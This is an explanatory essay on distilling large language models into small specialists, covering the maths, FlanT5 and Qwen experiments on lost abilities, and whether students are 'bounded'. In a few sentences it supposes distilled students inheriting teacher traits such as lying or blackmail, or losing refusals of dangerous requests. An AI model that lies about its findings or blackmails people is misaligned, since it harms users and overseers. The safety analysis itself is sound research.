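# Distilling large AI models into small specialists: what the student loses and what it inherits

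## How distillation makes a specialist, and what "bounded" would mean

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and expensive to run, and the student is usually small. Developers use distillation to compress a large model into a cheaper one. They also use it to make specialists, by collecting a general-purpose teacher's outputs on one kind of work and training a small student on them. A typical specialist reads source code and looks for security flaws.

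Small specialists are appealing mostly because they cost less. But some people also hope they will be safer than the general models they come from, because they would be good at one job, poor at the rest, and without aims of their own. Whether a distilled model fits that description depends a good deal on how the training works and what the student was like beforehand.

### Copying a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. A complete response to a prompt is called a rollout. A reasoning model's rollout usually includes a chain of thought, which is the working it writes before its answer.

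The simpler form of distillation uses only the teacher's text. A developer sends the teacher many prompts from the chosen field, stores the responses, and trains the student to predict each token in them from the ones before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of an existing model on example prompts and responses, except that the teacher wrote the responses. It works even when the teacher is available only through a paid interface that returns nothing but text.

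The other form uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "the function copies the input without checking its", and only three tokens could come next.

| Next token | Teacher, p | Student, q | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| length | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| size | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| type | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 |

The last column sums to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), the usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher. Here it is about 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

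Training lowers this number by adjusting the student's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is q − p, which is −0.2 for "length" and 0.1 for each of the other two. A training step moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope, so the logit for "length" rises and the other two fall.

If the student trains on text alone and the stored rollout continues with "length", it trains as though the right probabilities were 1, 0 and 0. The slopes are then −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a much bigger push towards one word. Another rollout has "size" at that point and pushes towards that word instead. Over many rollouts, the pushes average out to −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 again. The losses also match on average, apart from the teacher's own unpredictability, which no student can remove. That unpredictability accounts for 0.802 of the average loss of 0.887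 nats on the teacher's sampled tokens, and the remaining 0.085 is the divergence in the table. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the general identity. Sampled text is therefore a noisy version of the teacher's probabilities, and a developer who trains on text alone is still pulling the student towards the whole distribution.

Both forms, as described so far, train the student on passages that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues from its own text, including its mistakes, and it may not have been trained to recover from them. In the worst case, a small error rate ε at each step can lead to a total error of order εT² over T steps. On-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng survey, addresses this by having the student generate the rollout and the teacher supply its probabilities at each point. Developers often pair this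 with the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which is 0.092 nats in the example and grows steeply when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability.

### From digits to DeepSeek

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) gave distillation its name, though it credits Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version of the idea. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW might get a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times greater than its probability of being a carrot, and a student trained on both numbers learns something about how the teacher generalises. To give the small probabilities more influence on training, they divided the logits by a "temperature" before computing probabilities. At temperature 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1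 above would flatten to roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small one trained in the normal way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples the student saw. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes came from a single number, its bias for answering "3", which was too low. When the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits.

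That result is awkward for anyone who expects to bound a student by choosing its training examples. It is a limited precedent, because the network was tiny, the researchers chose the correction to suit the test set, and the student received an explicit probability for "3" with every image. A student trained on written answers about computer code gets no such direct information about chemistry. Still, in the paper that gave distillation its name, leaving a subject out of the examples did not keep it out of the student.

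Current practice uses both forms of training. Song and Zheng describe DeepSeek-R1's distilled students, which became strong reasoners by training only on the teacher's written reasoning, and the smaller Qwen3 models, which trained first on the teacher's outputs and then on-policy. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the on-policy stage took 1,800 GPU-hours and led to a better score on a mathematics contest than the reinforcement learning (training by reward) it replaced, which took 17,920. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to build the teacher. That omission is reasonable if the teacher already exists.

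Specialists can also be a step towards building a generalist. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model series from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes separate experts for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each expert starts from the same base model and goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning. A single student then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation. The result is a generalist, which is roughly the opposite of what someone hoping for bounded models would want.

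### What the student was before

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its initialisation is the weights it has when training starts. There are two very different ways to set these starting weights.

A student can start from random weights. Everything it learns must then come from the training data and the teacher's outputs, and it needs a great deal of both. The student can also start as a pretrained model, which has already learned some French, chemistry and history from an enormous body of general text. The developer then needs only enough examples to specialize it in the chosen field.

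Most domain students start from a pretrained model, because this takes much less compute. In an early example, Hinton and colleagues built 61 image specialists by copying a generalist's weights and adjusting them slightly. Half of each specialist's training examples came from its own subset of categories and half from everything else. The specialists trained in days, while the generalist had taken months. The researchers also advised against making such specialists much smaller, because a small network would lose the benefit of modelling the other categories.

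The word "specialist" is a little misleading for these models. The loss covers only the prompts in the training set, and nothing in it penalises a security model for still knowing French. The model's French may get worse as its weights change, but that would be an unintended side effect.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a substitute that takes fewer computing resources, called low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. In GPT-3, the large OpenAI model used in the paper, a matrix 12,288 numbers on a side holds about 151 million weights. If B and A have rank 4, so that each is four numbers across, they hold 98,304 between them. Adding matrices of this size to two of the matrices in each attention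 layer shrank the file for a new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

B starts at zero, so the specialist is identical to the general model when training begins. Anyone who has the addition can later subtract it to recover the general model intact, which Hu and colleagues recommend as a quick way to switch tasks.

Specialists usually do not need full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two methods across a wide range of ranks and reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning. LoRA falls behind when the data exceed what its small matrices can hold. Most specialist training stays below that limit, so a developer gives up little by leaving the general model's weights untouched.

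### Three questions about "bounded"

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued for bounded systems. He proposed many task-focused AI services in place of one general agent, and expected that abilities far from a service's task would be "reliably absent", because pressure for economy removes capacity the task does not use. One use he had in mind was defence, where security services prepared and tested in advance could hold hostile AI systems in check. In his account, a bounded system can still have wide knowledge. A translation system needs to know a lot about the world, but it is bounded because it only translates.

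A pretrained student could easily be bounded in that looser sense and still have plenty of other abilities that someone else could use. A stricter standard, which experiments can check, consists of three questions.

1. Is the student's off-domain ability low? In other words, does it do badly at tasks outside its field?
2. Does that ability stay low under a relearning test, in which a tester fine-tunes the student on the missing ability and measures how fast it returns?
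3. Is the student free of the teacher's unwanted traits? A trait is a disposition that shows across many situations, such as a habit of lying or a tendency to blackmail.

One test cannot settle all three, for reasons Wang (2026) gives in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*. Distillation makes the student resemble the teacher on whatever the training observes, but agreement there does not show whether, or how, the two differ elsewhere. Wang worries that students lose things their users want, such as well-judged confidence or the refusal of dangerous requests, while their headline scores hold up. Wang reports no new experiments in this position paper but cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% which accuracy scores had missed. The same reasoning applies to traits that users don't want the student to have.

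There are two reasonable ways to judge whether a student's off-domain ability is low. The absolute score matters to someone worried about misuse, because it indicates whether the model can help with chemistry, for example. Finding out what distillation did requires comparing the student with the same model before training, since a small model may be bad at chemistry simply because it is small.

Neither comparison shows whether a missing ability is gone or just unused. Suppose a security student answers every question with a report on software flaws. It will score zero in chemistry, but a few hundred ordinary chemistry examples might be enough to restore the ability, in which case the ability was latent. The student's starting weights matter more here than its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained student and a randomly initialised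 one to give nearly the same outputs, and the pretrained student regained the missing ability much faster. Since any model will learn something from enough examples, a fair relearning test compares the student with a model that never had the ability.

A student that passes the relearning test must have had low off-domain ability to begin with, and this is the only case where the answer to one question also answers another.

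A model's traits, meaning what it tends to do, are separate from its abilities, meaning what it can do. A student could fail every test outside computer security, even after retraining, and still lie about the flaws it finds in a bank's code. An honest student may also have abilities outside its specialty, such as chemistry. Developers can't rule out inherited traits by reading the training data, because in what researchers call subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no meaningful connection to it, such as lists of numbers. A pretrained student may also have had the trait before distillation, so a test for inheritance needs a control, either the same student before distillation or a copy of it distilled from a teacher without the trait.

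## FlanT5 trained for school arithmetic: a specialist that lost its general reasoning

The clearest early example of a distilled model that is good at one job and poor at the rest comes from *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (January 2023). Fu, Peng and colleagues trained small models on a large model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. The students got better at arithmetic, but their scores on a broad test of reasoning collapsed.

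These models are long obsolete and much weaker than the students of 2025 and 2026, such as the Qwen models trained on a teacher's written reasoning. But Fu and colleagues measured what their students lost as well as what they gained. Their main comparison has only question marks in the general reasoning columns for the three rival distillation papers.

### The capacity hypothesis

At the time, many researchers believed that only models above about 100 billion parameters could do chain-of-thought reasoning. Smaller models seemed to gain little from working through a problem step by step. Fu and colleagues argued that this was because a small model spreads its limited capacity over many tasks, while a large model has enough for all of them. They thought training could concentrate a small model's capacity on one task, making it better at that task and worse at others.

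"Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning" is inconsistent about how much general ability the specialised models lose. One passage says that small models "have to trade all generic abilities for one special ability", while another says that specialising "might come at a cost" on other benchmarks.

The hypothesis matters to anyone who wants a specialist with limited abilities. If arithmetic takes up capacity that general reasoning used to occupy, nobody can restore the general reasoning without losing some of the arithmetic, so the model's small size is a safeguard. If the general reasoning is only latent, it might be recovered without that loss, and low scores offer little protection.

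### Forty solutions to every problem

The students were FlanT5 models with 250 million, 760 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. FlanT5 is Google's T5, pretrained on general text and then trained further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The students therefore had plenty of general ability before they were trained for arithmetic.

The training questions came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned from human writers and described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 96 in all, and shares them among 16 people, who get six each. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in the set.

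The teacher was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that Fu and colleagues presumed to have at least 175 billion parameters. It wrote 40 chain-of-thought solutions to each of about 7,000 training questions. The researchers dropped the solutions with wrong answers, which left about 130,000 examples, a little under half. This filter can let through a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning, a problem Cobbe and colleagues had noted when they sorted solutions the same way.

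The students then learned to match the teacher's probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens at each step, but these usually accounted for nearly all of the probability, so the researchers set the rest to zero. A harder problem was that the two model families split text into tokens differently. The researchers aligned the two sequences with an algorithm similar to those biologists use to align DNA. Where one teacher token matched one student token, the student trained on the teacher's five probabilities. Elsewhere it trained on the single token in the text, as if the teacher had given that token a probability of 1.

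Matching probabilities made training converge faster than using the text alone, but accuracy ended up about the same.

The researchers also varied the layout of the examples. Some contained only a question (a zero-shot prompt), while others put four solved problems before the question so that the student could learn "in context" from the pattern. In both layouts, some examples asked for the answer alone and others for a chain of thought followed by the answer. The main students trained on a mixture of all four kinds.

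### What the students gained and lost

Fu and colleagues measured general ability with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen from a much larger collection because no language model had beaten the average human rater on them (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). The tasks include working out dates, following objects as people swap them, spotting sarcasm and evaluating logical expressions such as "(not True) or False". A tester can prompt a model to give only the answer or to reason first. By 2025 the best models scored above 90%, and Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues proposed a harder replacement in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025).

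The table gives accuracy in percent before and after specialisation. The third column averages three other arithmetic sets, MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP, which the students did not train on.

| Student | GSM8K | Other arithmetic | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3.0 → 13.4 | 5.0 → 21.6 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760M | 6.9 → 20.2 | 10.0 → 27.6 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
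| 3B | 13.5 → 22.4 | 20.8 → 31.5 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11B | 16.1 → 27.1 | 42.6 → 45.4 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The arithmetic gains are real but modest. The three other sets contain similar primary-school problems about different things, such as animals instead of food, and the two larger students gained less on them than the two smaller ones. The largest student, with 11 billion parameters, gained 11.3 points on MultiArith and 1.1 on ASDiv but lost 4.1 on SVAMP.

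Fu and colleagues point out that this student averaged 40.8 over all four arithmetic sets, while LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, averaged 35.9. The lead over LaMDA is less impressive because the ordinary FlanT5 of the student's size already averaged 36.0.

The losses on BIG-Bench Hard were much larger than the gains in arithmetic, and they came early. The researchers tested each student after every 10,000 training examples. After the first 10,000, the 3-billion-parameter student's chain-of-thought score had already fallen to zero, and its answer-only accuracy had dropped from about 30% to about 10%. Arithmetic improved gradually and levelled off at around 90,000 examples, but the chain-of-thought score never recovered.

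Most of the loss in general reasoning came before most of the gain in arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the capacity hypothesis. If the student lost general reasoning because arithmetic took up its capacity, we would expect the loss to keep pace with the gain.

The effect of size doesn't fit very well either. The 11-billion-parameter student should have had the most spare capacity, and it did keep about 41% of its answer-only score. But the 760-million-parameter student kept about a fifth, while the 3-billion-parameter student kept only 8%. With chain of thought, the scores of all four students fell to roughly zero.

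### Why zero is a suspicious score

Random guessing would average about 22% on BIG-Bench Hard, even with a score of zero on ten of the 23 tasks. Kazemi and colleagues note that eight tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five. Guessing would score at least 50% on the eight and at least 20% on the five.

All eight specialists scored below chance, including the largest, at 19.6. The ordinary 250-million-parameter model scored 24.2, barely above chance, so it had little general reasoning to lose. Bad reasoning alone would not normally take a model so far below chance. More likely, the student wrote something the scorer could not accept as an answer.

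The scoring method can make a large difference. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, tested a 3-billion-parameter T5 that had never had instruction training. On the classification tasks, they counted the listed option that the model gave the highest probability as its answer. This T5 scored about 27 on BIG-Bench Hard. Fu and colleagues' student of the same size would probably have scored far above 3.2 under that procedure, even if its reasoning had deteriorated.

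A student that fails a task may have lost the skill, meaning it cannot do the task however someone asks, or only the format, meaning it can still do the task but no longer answers in the required form. Every example in the arithmetic training led to a number, whereas BIG-Bench Hard often requires a letter, a name or the word "True", so a student that treats every question as a sum will fail almost all of the benchmark.

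Other fine-tuned models have failed in the same way. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues trained mT5, a multilingual relative of T5 with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another by answering "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of unrelated trivia questions with one of those two words. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

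Wang and colleagues also showed that a model learns the format of the answers before their content. They shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data, so a model could learn the format from it but not the content. At the start of training, the real and shuffled data pushed the model's weights in almost the same direction. After 400 steps, the two directions had little in common. This would explain why Fu and colleagues' students lost so much before they had learned much arithmetic.

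A fine-tuned model can seem to have forgotten a skill it still has. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. After training, one of them answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. When meals were described in other languages, the share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. But the average error of the estimates for those meals also fell, from 85.6 to 59.6, so the models could evidently still read the descriptions.

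Fu and colleagues also found that the format of the training examples mattered. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter student only on zero-shot examples, it gradually lost the ability to use solved problems placed in the prompt. It could then solve GSM8K arithmetic problems presented alone, but not ones preceded by solved examples. When they trained it on examples that included solved problems, it could handle both formats. They recommended mixing the two and did so for their main students. This did not prevent the drop in BIG-Bench Hard scores, presumably because all of the training examples were still arithmetic.

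*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained models on the same arithmetic data, GSM8K, and tracked their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. MMLU accuracy fell much more when the arithmetic data and the exam used the same labels, such as "Question" and "Answer". Switching one of them to "Problem" and "Result" protected the exam score, and the models learned arithmetic about equally well.

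An apparent loss sometimes disappears when the answer format changes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned models showed a loss of 3.0 points in common-sense reasoning. With a constrained answer format, the result on the same questions was a gain of 1.7 points. But the original loss was small, and it would be rash to assume that answer format fully explains a drop of 36 points.

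*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) also suggests a plausible explanation for what happens inside the network. The researchers taught a transformer facts about invented people, then trained it on new facts whose answers came from only part of the range it had learned. Early in this second stage, the internal representations of old and new facts shifted in the same direction, towards the new answers, and recall of old facts with answers outside that part collapsed. But the differences between the old facts had mostly survived, and when the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared. Arithmetic training narrows the range of answers in a similar way, because every answer is a number. However, Palit and colleagues studied recall, and reasoning may behave differently.

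### Whether the students had run out of room

Several results suggest that FlanT5 was not near its capacity limit. A shortage of capacity is still possible, since small models have limits and a student could lose a format early and some real skill later.

Kim and colleagues also used the 3-billion and 11-billion FlanT5 models as students, with Codex, the OpenAI model family that included code-davinci-002, as the teacher. They collected 1.84 million written explanations across 1,060 tasks instead of one. With chain of thought, the smaller student's BIG-Bench Hard score rose from 34.1 to 38.4 and the larger one's from 38.6 to 42.2. The variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than the number of examples, since in a separate comparison 10,000 examples spread over all the tasks helped more than 180,000 from only nine.

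So these students can be distilled from a similar teacher without losing their general reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues scored answers more leniently on format and did not train their students to excel at arithmetic. The capacity hypothesis could still hold for students trained to excel at it.

*TinyGSM* (2023), however, showed that small models could learn far more arithmetic than Fu and colleagues' students had. It reports 81.5% on GSM8K from models of 1.3 billion parameters, trained on a large body of synthetic problems with solutions written as Python programs. The architecture and training were different, so the comparison is loose, but the 3-billion-parameter student that scored 22.4% had probably not reached the limit of what a model its size could learn about arithmetic.

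*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) offers more recent evidence on whether a small model can learn a new skill and keep its old ones. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each. In 13 of the 14 cases, the model's score collapsed on at least one unrelated benchmark. They then split each change in the weights into strong and weak components, kept the strong ones and undid the rest. Without any further training, this recovered about 81% of the lost performance on average and kept 97% of the performance on the new task. For these two models, at least, learning the new skill did not require most of the damage.

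The zeros are probably mostly a loss of format. How much reasoning was also lost is unknown, because Fu and colleagues did not run a relearning test. A raw T5 of the same size, which never had FlanT5's instruction training, could have served as the comparison. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports recovery experiments of this kind on a model whose performance on an old task had collapsed within 150 training steps. Recovered accuracy was close to 100% at that point and 96% at the end of training on the new task.

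## Qwen students trained on a teacher's reasoning: is the loss still there?

Fu and colleagues' FlanT5 students improved somewhat at arithmetic, but their general reasoning scores collapsed. Small models are now much more capable before distillation, and their teachers write far longer chains of thought. Yet distillation can still make students from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, worse than they were before. Oddly, the best-documented loss is in mathematics, the subject they were trained on.

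### Maths students that got worse at maths

The finding came out of a dispute about the capacity gap, the idea that a student may learn less from a very strong teacher than from a modest one because the strong teacher's reasoning is too advanced for it to follow. Fu and colleagues' capacity hypothesis is a separate idea about how many skills fit in one small model.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on teachers' solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. One comparison was between a teacher with 3 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. The other was between two teachers with 32 billion parameters each, one that wrote short solutions and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, that wrote long solutions with frequent revisions and restarts. The researchers kept only the problems that both teachers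 in a pair had solved, which left 4,539 examples for the first comparison and 5,383 for the second.

The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' scores after training, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. These range from GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, to AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students.

| Student | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
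| 0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short reasoning, and larger ones did better when trained on long reasoning. The evidence that small students need small teachers is weaker. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score differs by 0.8 points between the two teachers, and a single AIME problem changes that average by about 0.7 points, because AIME has only 30 problems and makes up a fifth of the average.

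The table doesn't show the students' scores before training. For *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the experiment on the same six Qwen students with Li and colleagues' published code and data, and tested each student before and after distillation. In most configurations, distillation lowered the score. In those cases, the "better" teacher in the table was the one that lowered it less.

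This result is stranger than the FlanT5 one, because the FlanT5 students at least improved at what they practised. It also leaves open how the students perform outside mathematics, since all five benchmarks are mathematical.

### Too many updates, or too few examples

Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect that forgetting is the cause. The Qwen2.5 students had already been trained extensively and were good at mathematics, so training on several thousand solutions in another model's style may have overwritten something better than what the students learned from them.

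Kajitsuka and colleagues' best evidence comes from a remedy that Li and colleagues had proposed, which mixed one part of long reasoning, or of the large teacher's solutions, with four parts of the easier kind. On MATH and the AMC contest, the 3-billion-parameter student scored more than 8 points higher with the mixture than with long reasoning alone. But the mixed runs processed 20 examples per update to the weights, while the ordinary runs processed two, so the mixed runs made a tenth as many updates. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that fewer updates consistently meant a smaller loss in performance. When they gave ordinary distillation the same large batches, a student trained on the 72-billion-parameter teacher's solutions did at least as well as one trained on the mixture.

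So some of the damage came from the training recipe, and a developer might avoid that part by tuning the recipe. Kajitsuka and colleagues add that the experiment cannot distinguish forgetting from a clash between the teacher's style and the student's.

The students' style certainly changed. Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking in the student's predictions moved most were mainly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Responses from students trained on long reasoning averaged 3,385 tokens, compared with 576 for those trained on short reasoning. In one example, a student kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped. A response that never reaches an answer scores zero however much mathematics the student knows, much as the FlanT5 students' answers did when they were in the wrong format.

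The amount of training data also matters, and more can be better. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy after training on 8,000 long chains of thought. Its responses also became much longer. With further examples, all the models in the study recovered, the larger ones faster and more fully. Li and colleagues used fewer than 8,000 examples, so their students may have stopped training near their lowest accuracy. That is a guess, since nobody has extended those runs, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding about updates. Possibly a little training does little harm, a moderate amount does a lot, and a very large amount makes up for the harm.

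### Where the student has more to learn

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where distillation should help. They returned to BIG-Bench Hard, the collection on which the FlanT5 students had collapsed, and picked the 15 tasks where the teachers' average score beat the students' by more than 30 points. They trained the students on three-fifths of each task's examples and tested them on the rest. They later added three tasks where the gap was between 20 and 30 points.

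The table shows percent accuracy before distillation and the range across four teachers after it. The first pair of columns averages the 15 tasks. In those columns, the "before" figures come from all the examples in each task and the "after" figures from only the held-out ones, so small differences between them mean little.

| Student | 15 tasks, before | After | Multistep arithmetic, before | After | Object counting, before | After |
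|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 45.2–49.7 | 27 | 58–89 | 48 | 26–53 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2–69.6 | 67 | 65–93 | 56 | 44–53 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6–76.8 | 90 | 83–98 | 62 | 45–52 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4–82.9 | 95 | 73–96 | 82 | 40–56 |

On the 15 tasks, the gains were large at every student size, and the smaller students roughly doubled their scores. But at least one student ended up below its starting score on four of the tasks with one pair of teachers, and on five with the other. For example, the 7-billion-parameter student answered 94.5% of the questions about a table of penguins correctly before distillation, and between 79.7% and 88.1% afterward.

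The worst losses were in object counting. The largest of these students lost at least 26 points with every teacher, although all four teachers scored about 90% or more. The students started between 48% and 82%, and most ended near 50%. In multistep arithmetic, the smallest student improved greatly, while the largest got worse with three of the four teachers.

These results fit the forgetting explanation fairly well, because a student that is already good at a task can gain little from at most 150 examples and can lose a good deal. The results fit poorly with the expectation, based on FlanT5, that the smallest models suffer most.

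Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that the capacity gap should decide which teacher a developer chooses, though they do not deny that it exists. The expected pattern is that weaker teachers produce better small students. Among the tasks where distillation worked, this pattern appeared in 8 of 11 comparisons between a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 72-billion-parameter one, but in only 2 of 10 comparisons between short and long reasoning. When they repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no pattern held up. However, none of those four tasks was among the eight that showed the expected pattern when comparing teacher sizes, so the repeats did not test the strongest evidence for the gap.

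A strong teacher also has an advantage that Li and colleagues' design removed. It solves more problems, so it supplies more examples. In a task about closing brackets, the 72-billion-parameter teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the 14-billion-parameter teacher supplied 49. Their students differed by an average of 18.5 points, which shrank to 3.25 when both sets of students trained on the same problems.

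### Training on maths, improving at science

All of the students so far learned from text that a teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The score is ln(p/q), where p is the probability the teacher would have given the token and q is the probability the student gave it. In the earlier example about a function that copies its input, "length" would score ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, and "type" would score ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

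Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student solves it as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fall on the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong answer at the end gets no penalty, because it is entirely predictable from the words before it.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, used this method to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics alone for 100 steps, then tested it on two benchmarks outside mathematics. Its score rose from 38.9 to 54.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but fell slightly from 26.3 to 25.9 on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

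In this experiment the student was larger than its teacher, the reverse of ordinary distillation. The student had 8 billion parameters and probably more knowledge to draw on. The teacher had 4 billion and had started out slightly worse at mathematics, scoring 14.9 against the student's 17.0. Reinforcement learning had since raised the teacher's mathematics score to 48.8, and the teacher scored 51.8 on GPQA-Diamond. It was ahead of the student on both when distillation began.

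That helps explain the science result. The student ran in its "non-thinking" mode, without a long chain of thought, and may simply have learned to work through problems more thoroughly. Another experiment by Thinking Machines Lab supports this reading. The lab used on-policy distillation to train a base model on a single calculus problem, with 5,120 graded attempts, and the model roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. One problem can't teach everything AIME tests, so the base model must already have had most of the ability.

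Yu and colleagues read the drop on IFBench as a sign that the student had absorbed its teacher's limitations, but a change of 0.4 points is too small to be strong evidence of that. They also built a different teaching signal, based on how the small teacher had improved rather than on its outputs alone. They subtracted the small teacher's logits before reinforcement learning from its logits afterward, then added a multiple of the difference to the untrained student's logits. The student trained on this signal scored 56.5 in science and 27.0 on instructions, above both the ordinary student and the small teacher.

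The experiment shows that training on one subject can raise ability in another, but not that the on-policy method was the reason, because no conventionally trained student took the two outside tests.

Distillation can help on text unlike the training material even when the student starts from random weights. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained students on educational web pages while also training them to match a teacher's probabilities. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, on held-out pages of the same kind and on 11 other collections that included code, court judgments and medical research. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, the largest improvement over ordinary pretraining was 4.3% on the held-out pages and 8.9% on the other collections. One weak teacher made the student 0.3% worse on the held-out pages but 1.6%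 better on the other collections.

Lu and Liu also found something like a capacity gap. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters improved the student's accuracy on question-answering benchmarks by 4.3%, while the one with 8 billion improved it by 2.8%. But the training data was a broad crawl of educational pages, so these results show little about training a specialist on narrower data such as vulnerable code.

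Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Probing to Refine* that distilled models generalise worse than their teachers because copying fixed answers rewards memorising patterns. For example, a student that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 may fail when asked which number minus 2 gives 3. When the researchers rewrote test questions, for instance by changing a premise or asking for a justification, distilled models struggled more than the teacher. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the teacher in their illustration, also wrote the altered questions, which may have given it an advantage. A student that generalises worse than its teacher may still generalise better than it did before training, which is the comparison relevant to Yu and colleagues' result.

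### An assistant that forgot its manners

Thinking Machines Lab tested more directly whether a specialist loses its general abilities and whether they come back. To build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, its researchers trained Qwen3-8B on them. They measured the model's knowledge of the documents and its score on IF-eval, an older test of instruction-following.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction-following |
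|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The first loss came from training on documents, not from distillation, but a specialist's developer would expect this sort of loss. Mixing in chat examples written by Qwen3-8B itself prevented most of it, but no mixture prevented all of it. LoRA also failed to protect the skill, and the model learned less about the company with LoRA.

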